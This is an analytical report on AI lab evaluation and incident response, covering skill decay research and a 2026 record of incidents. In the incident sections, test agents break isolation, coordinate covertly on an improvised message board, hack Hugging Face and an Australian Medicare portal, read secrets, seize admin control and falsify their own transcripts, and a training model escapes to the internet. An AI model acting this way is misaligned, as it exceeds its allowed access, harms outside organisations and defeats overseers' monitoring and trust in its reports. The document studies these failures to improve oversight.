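### Uses with no past record

Deployment Simulation is good evidence that past launches can improve later tests. Conversations with real users are useful because they are varied and because models rarely classify them as tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified about 5 percent of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the material from each group of traditional evaluations.

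Most of what the company keeps is data and software, so it loses little when an evaluator leaves. The data also seem to age slowly. When the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A lab that had never launched anything could also use WildChat, which weakens the argument that each lab has to learn from its own launches.

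OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10 percent chance of including it. Evaluators still have to look for such rare failures deliberately, with difficult prompts and simulated attacks.

New abilities are even harder, because people can't have used an old model for something it couldn't do. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from fairly similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

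The researchers made some progress with coding agents. An agent changes files and sends requests, so running an unreleased one on live systems could cause the harm that evaluators want to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model then picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6 percent without this help.

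This required records of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used an earlier coding agent. OpenAI could collect these internal records without a launch, but it needed a predecessor that did the same kind of work. OpenAI's long-running model had no close predecessor, so staff had to write new tests based on its failures.

A lab preparing its first agent that can spend customers' money would have no such sessions to replay. It might have millions of conversations in which people asked a chat model what to buy. Replaying them would show how the agent talks about a purchase, but not whether it would pay a fraudster.

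## Incident response and skill decay between emergencies

Incident responders get far less regular practice than trust-and-safety staff, who see common scams every day. A lab may go months without a serious emergency, and whoever is on duty then has to do things they last did a year ago or have never done. Paramedics in Mississippi got slower with each day since their last trauma run. Psychologists have measured similar losses in many other skills.

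### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies that tested people after they learned a skill and again after a period without practice. They expressed the change in standard deviations. A change of −1 means that, after the gap, the average person scored below about 84 percent of newly trained people.

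| Time without practice | Average change | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Under a day | About 0 | 3 |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

The losses are large, but they don't grow steadily. People who waited one to three months lost less skill than people who waited a week, presumably because each row comes from different studies of different tasks. The last row is based on only three results, and 88 percent of the data came from laboratories. So people can lose a lot of skill within weeks, but an AI lab can't use the table to decide when to schedule retraining.

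*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer and much larger analysis of 457 reports, estimated a steady rate of loss. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The analysis covers only skills that involve movement, such as surgical procedures, so it is at best a rough guide to how a responder's judgement fades.

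Arthur and colleagues also found that accuracy declined more than speed, with an average loss of 1.00 on tasks scored by accuracy and 0.32 on those scored by speed. A responder who last practised a year ago may therefore still work fast but make more mistakes, and a lab that only timed its responders wouldn't notice the mistakes.

### Hands, memory and judgement

An emergency can require a physical routine, recall of a procedure and judgement about what is happening. Someone trying to revive a patient, for example, has to press hard enough on the chest, remember the next step and work out why the heart stopped. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 on physical tasks and 1.15 on mental ones, but they did not separate recall from judgement.

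Resuscitation skills can fade badly. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. In another study it cites, practising doctors were better at the skills they used more often, with a correlation of 0.60, though part of that correlation may reflect doctors choosing work they are good at.

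Research on airline pilots comes closer to separating manual skill from judgement. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. Even pilots who said they seldom practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. The researchers had no earlier scores to compare, so they couldn't show that anyone had got worse. But pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks.

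An AI lab's responders are in a similar position, because software does most of the monitoring. Their work, such as revoking a password, also depends almost entirely on cognitive rather than manual skills, and cognitive skills seem to fade faster.

Written checklists can help with recall. How much people need them is unclear, because research conflicts on how well people remember fixed sequences such as preflight checks. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained these better than open-ended tasks, while *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found the reverse. Checklists help less with judgement, since a responder can look up whom to call about a dangerous model but still has to recognize that the model is dangerous.

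### Refresher training

Short, frequent practice can keep a skill fresh. In the randomized trial *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills* (Anderson et al., 2019), health workers practised CPR on a manikin at different intervals for a year. At the end, 58 percent of those who trained monthly gave excellent CPR, compared with 26 percent of those who trained every three months, 21 percent every six months and 15 percent once a year.

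The trial measured performance on a manikin, not patient survival. Only 26 people finished in the monthly group, compared with 46 to 48 in each of the other groups, so those who finished the monthly training may have been the most motivated.

Maternity care offers some evidence on whether training for rare emergencies reduces actual harm. In shoulder dystocia, a baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is out, and staff have minutes to free it. *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott et al., 2008) compared births at an English hospital before and after it began training all its maternity staff for this emergency on a simulator. The share of shoulder dystocia births in which the baby was injured fell from 9.3 percent to 2.3 percent. The study was not randomized, so other improvements in care may explain some of the fall. It is still more relevant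 here than most studies of skill because it measured injuries in a rare emergency.

Tatel cites military research in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore skills such as operating a tank's gun. Rehearsing under realistic conditions may help. In Arthur and colleagues' analysis, people lost 0.94 standard deviations when they took the second test in the same setting as the first and 2.07 when the setting was different, though the second figure rests on only four results. Still, a responder who rehearses around a conference table may struggle the first time she has to find the right control during a real incident.

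### What a serious AI incident requires

To respond to an incident, a lab has to detect the problem, decide to stop the model, contain the damage, notify those affected and review what happened. The judgements in the last column below are inferences from what launches involve.

| Step | What staff have to do | Practice from an ordinary launch |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recognize that an odd signal means a model is doing something dangerous | Plenty with outages and abusive users, little with models acting on their own |
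| Authority to stop | Halt a model or a test, perhaps on thin evidence | Some, when staff roll back a faulty update |
| Containment | Close every route the model has opened and find every running copy | Little, because going back to an older model doesn't undo access an agent has gained elsewhere |
| Notification | Find and warn people who may never have dealt with the lab | Rare |
| Review | Establish what happened and change the controls | Common, if the next launch leaves enough time |

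OpenAI went through all five steps several times in 2026. The four incidents below all happened during testing or training, and none involved a launch.

### Three warnings before Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

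OpenAI had at least three chances to notice earlier, according to its own account. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using such a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

The second chance came on June 27, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research environment, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and worked out that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

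The agents' activity knocked that service out, and on July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, removed the stolen access and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Responders had identified it only eight days earlier, and skills don't usually fade that fast. The information didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests. More practice at handling alerts might not have helped unless it included passing on what earlier responders had found.

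The response on July 5 also resembles the nurses' workarounds. Staff quickly repaired a serious fault and told the software's developer about it the next day. But they treated the episode mainly as a security hole in one service, even though they also had models that kept looking for such holes.

### From the alert to the shutdown

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data had been affected.

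OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, over a week after the break-in began. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took administrator control of a research cluster.

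On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. The two sides compared findings and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21.

Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI needed ten days to be sure, or nearly sure, that it had found them all. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was off. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down an overlooked version from the same family.

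OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts. If a responder can't establish that the alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged, they are now expected to pause the activity. If staff had followed such a rule on July 19, they would have stopped the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the July alert was about unusual account activity and might not have counted as severe.

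The rule matters because responders now need evidence to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 the question seems to have been whether the evidence was strong enough to stop it. OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run. This is useful, but a responder who has never stopped an expensive run may still hesitate to do so.

### Safeguards that nobody had switched on

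OpenAI already had tools that could have helped. Its released products use an automatic reviewer that checks what a model is about to do. When staff later ran this reviewer on records of the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also monitored models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most employees' use of coding agents, but not in these tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because staff improved the monitors using what they learned from the attack. The improved monitors won't necessarily detect the next incident.

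Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence in the record on whether experience carries over. OpenAI had learned to supervise agents in its products and in employees' daily work, and had built what it learned into software, where it wouldn't fade as people's skills do. It still didn't apply that supervision to the tests, partly because evaluators deliberately switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. They could have left the monitors running without blocking anything.

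### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Australia's Medicare system and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI says the agent did not access personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of this in August, while checking past activity because of Hugging Face. OpenAI told the government on September 10 by emailing a publicly listed address.

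The government therefore learned of the event 84 days after it happened, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said staff "wanted to understand more of the facts" before they spoke to anyone affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also told the hearing staff saw it as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

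Confirming the facts before announcing a fault is usually a good habit in a launch, because a premature announcement may alarm millions of people for nothing. But the Australian government could have used those weeks to check its own logs. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have found the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organizations of incidents involving its agents. Kwon said the company's practice is to notify people at once, even with partial information, and that it would support a legal duty to report. A clear duty would help with the decision that went wrong, because staff would no longer have to invent a standard while working out what had happened.

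### September

In September, an OpenAI model in training escaped to the live internet, and OpenAI caught it within minutes. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, so it isn't certain how much the escape contributed to the pause.

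KBC also reports that, the week before the hearing, real-time alarms in training allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

| Incident | When OpenAI noticed | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 18 | August | September 10 |
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Alert on July 19, connection made on July 20 | July 20 |
| Training run, September | Alert within 15 minutes | – |
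| New South Wales, around the end of September | By real-time alarm | Within 48 hours |

Four events can't establish a learning curve, even though the times in the middle column fall from weeks to days to minutes. The improvement in detection is probably real, and OpenAI's explanation for it is plausible. But the events are hardly repetitions of one task. Staff found the Medicare breach by searching old records, while an alarm alerted them to the September escape. The table also includes only incidents OpenAI knows about, so it would be missing any other agent that got out in September without triggering an alarm and hasn't been found yet.

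The improvement came mainly from adding monitors where there had been none. This is valuable organizational learning, but it provides little evidence about whether the people on call have become better at interpreting ambiguous signals.

Notification doesn't follow the same pattern. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but took at least ten days to tell Australia about something it learned of weeks later. Practice alone should have made the second notification easier, but the circumstances differed. Hugging Face had already announced that it was under attack, OpenAI was its customer, and engineers on both sides could compare evidence. In Australia, OpenAI had to bring bad news to a government that suspected nothing. Experience with the first notification apparently did little to help with the second.

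The dates also come almost entirely from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research sent three people to the company for a total of six days, and their agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for improvement. They could confirm a good deal about what the agents did but not how staff handled the earlier warnings. OpenAI has been fairly candid about those warnings, accepting that some of them should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs the company missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise focuses on gaps in monitoring and governance.

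Despite these limits, the record helps identify the slow steps. Responders quickly repaired broken systems and traced activity once they were looking for it, but they were slow to recognize that a strange event was dangerous, stop a test, find every copy of a model, and warn an outsider who didn't already know. Launches give teams the least practice in these slow steps, except for detecting ordinary abuse.

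### Making time for review

Reviewing an incident of this kind takes an enormous amount of work. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Its investigators also couldn't take the records at face value, because in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some of what they appeared to have done, though only on a small scale. Few people are likely to have had practice investigating agents that falsify their own records.

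OpenAI's wider search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. To free up people, the company paused some of its training in August and moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

Anthropic took similar steps after its own models broke into outside organizations during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, 2026, describes how the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations, paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and reassigned staff.

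Both companies got time to learn by stopping other work. That fits the earlier argument about release frequency, but it also means that companies may never review smaller incidents, because none will stop training for each one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. With a good log, whoever answered the alert in June would at least have seen the observation from late May.

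Reassigned staff increase capacity, but many will be new to incident work and to one another. When they return to their old jobs, they take what they learned with them. Neither company has shown how much of that experience its permanent responders kept.

### Drills or launches

If twelve people take turns leading a lab's incident response and the lab has three serious incidents a year, each person will lead one about every four years. If their skills fade at anything like the rate in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, they will have lost what they learned from one incident long before they lead the next. A half-day drill every three months would let each of them rehearse 16 times in between.

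More launches would fill that gap only if they went badly. A smooth launch gives responders some practice with alerts, rollbacks and worried customers, but none in stopping a test that researchers want to finish.

A drill can target the slow steps. A lab could show a responder the evidence that was available on June 27, mixed in with alerts from harmless tests, and ask which runs she would stop. It could hide a copy of a model somewhere in its systems and see whether staff find it. For notification, someone could pick a random organization, perhaps a hospital in another country, and give the team an hour to reach a person there who could act. That exercise would take one morning, and the team would probably have learned from it that a public email address isn't good enough.

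Drills also let a lab measure whether a team is improving. Eight exercises of similar difficulty would show this, but eight real emergencies would differ too much to compare. The lab should count wrong decisions as well as response times, since accuracy seems to fade first. If it measured only time, a responder could get a perfect score by stopping every test within 30 seconds, whether or not the test needed to be stopped.

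Drills are limited by what their designers can imagine. The people who designed OpenAI's test environment did not expect isolated agents to build a message board, and they probably would not have written an exercise about one. Public use produces surprises that nobody at the company would think of, but the 2026 surprises that mattered most to incident response came from tests and training runs, where labs already see plenty of strange behaviour. Labs can turn each case into an exercise for people who weren't there.

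Using live agents in a drill would make it more realistic but also more dangerous, because the Hugging Face incident began as a test. For most purposes, a lab can replay recorded alerts to its staff instead. The controls for stopping a model are an exception, since a responder learns most about them by using them. A lab could let her shut down a real but unimportant training run without warning the researchers who own it. This would annoy them, but she would learn whether she really has the authority the incident plan gives her.
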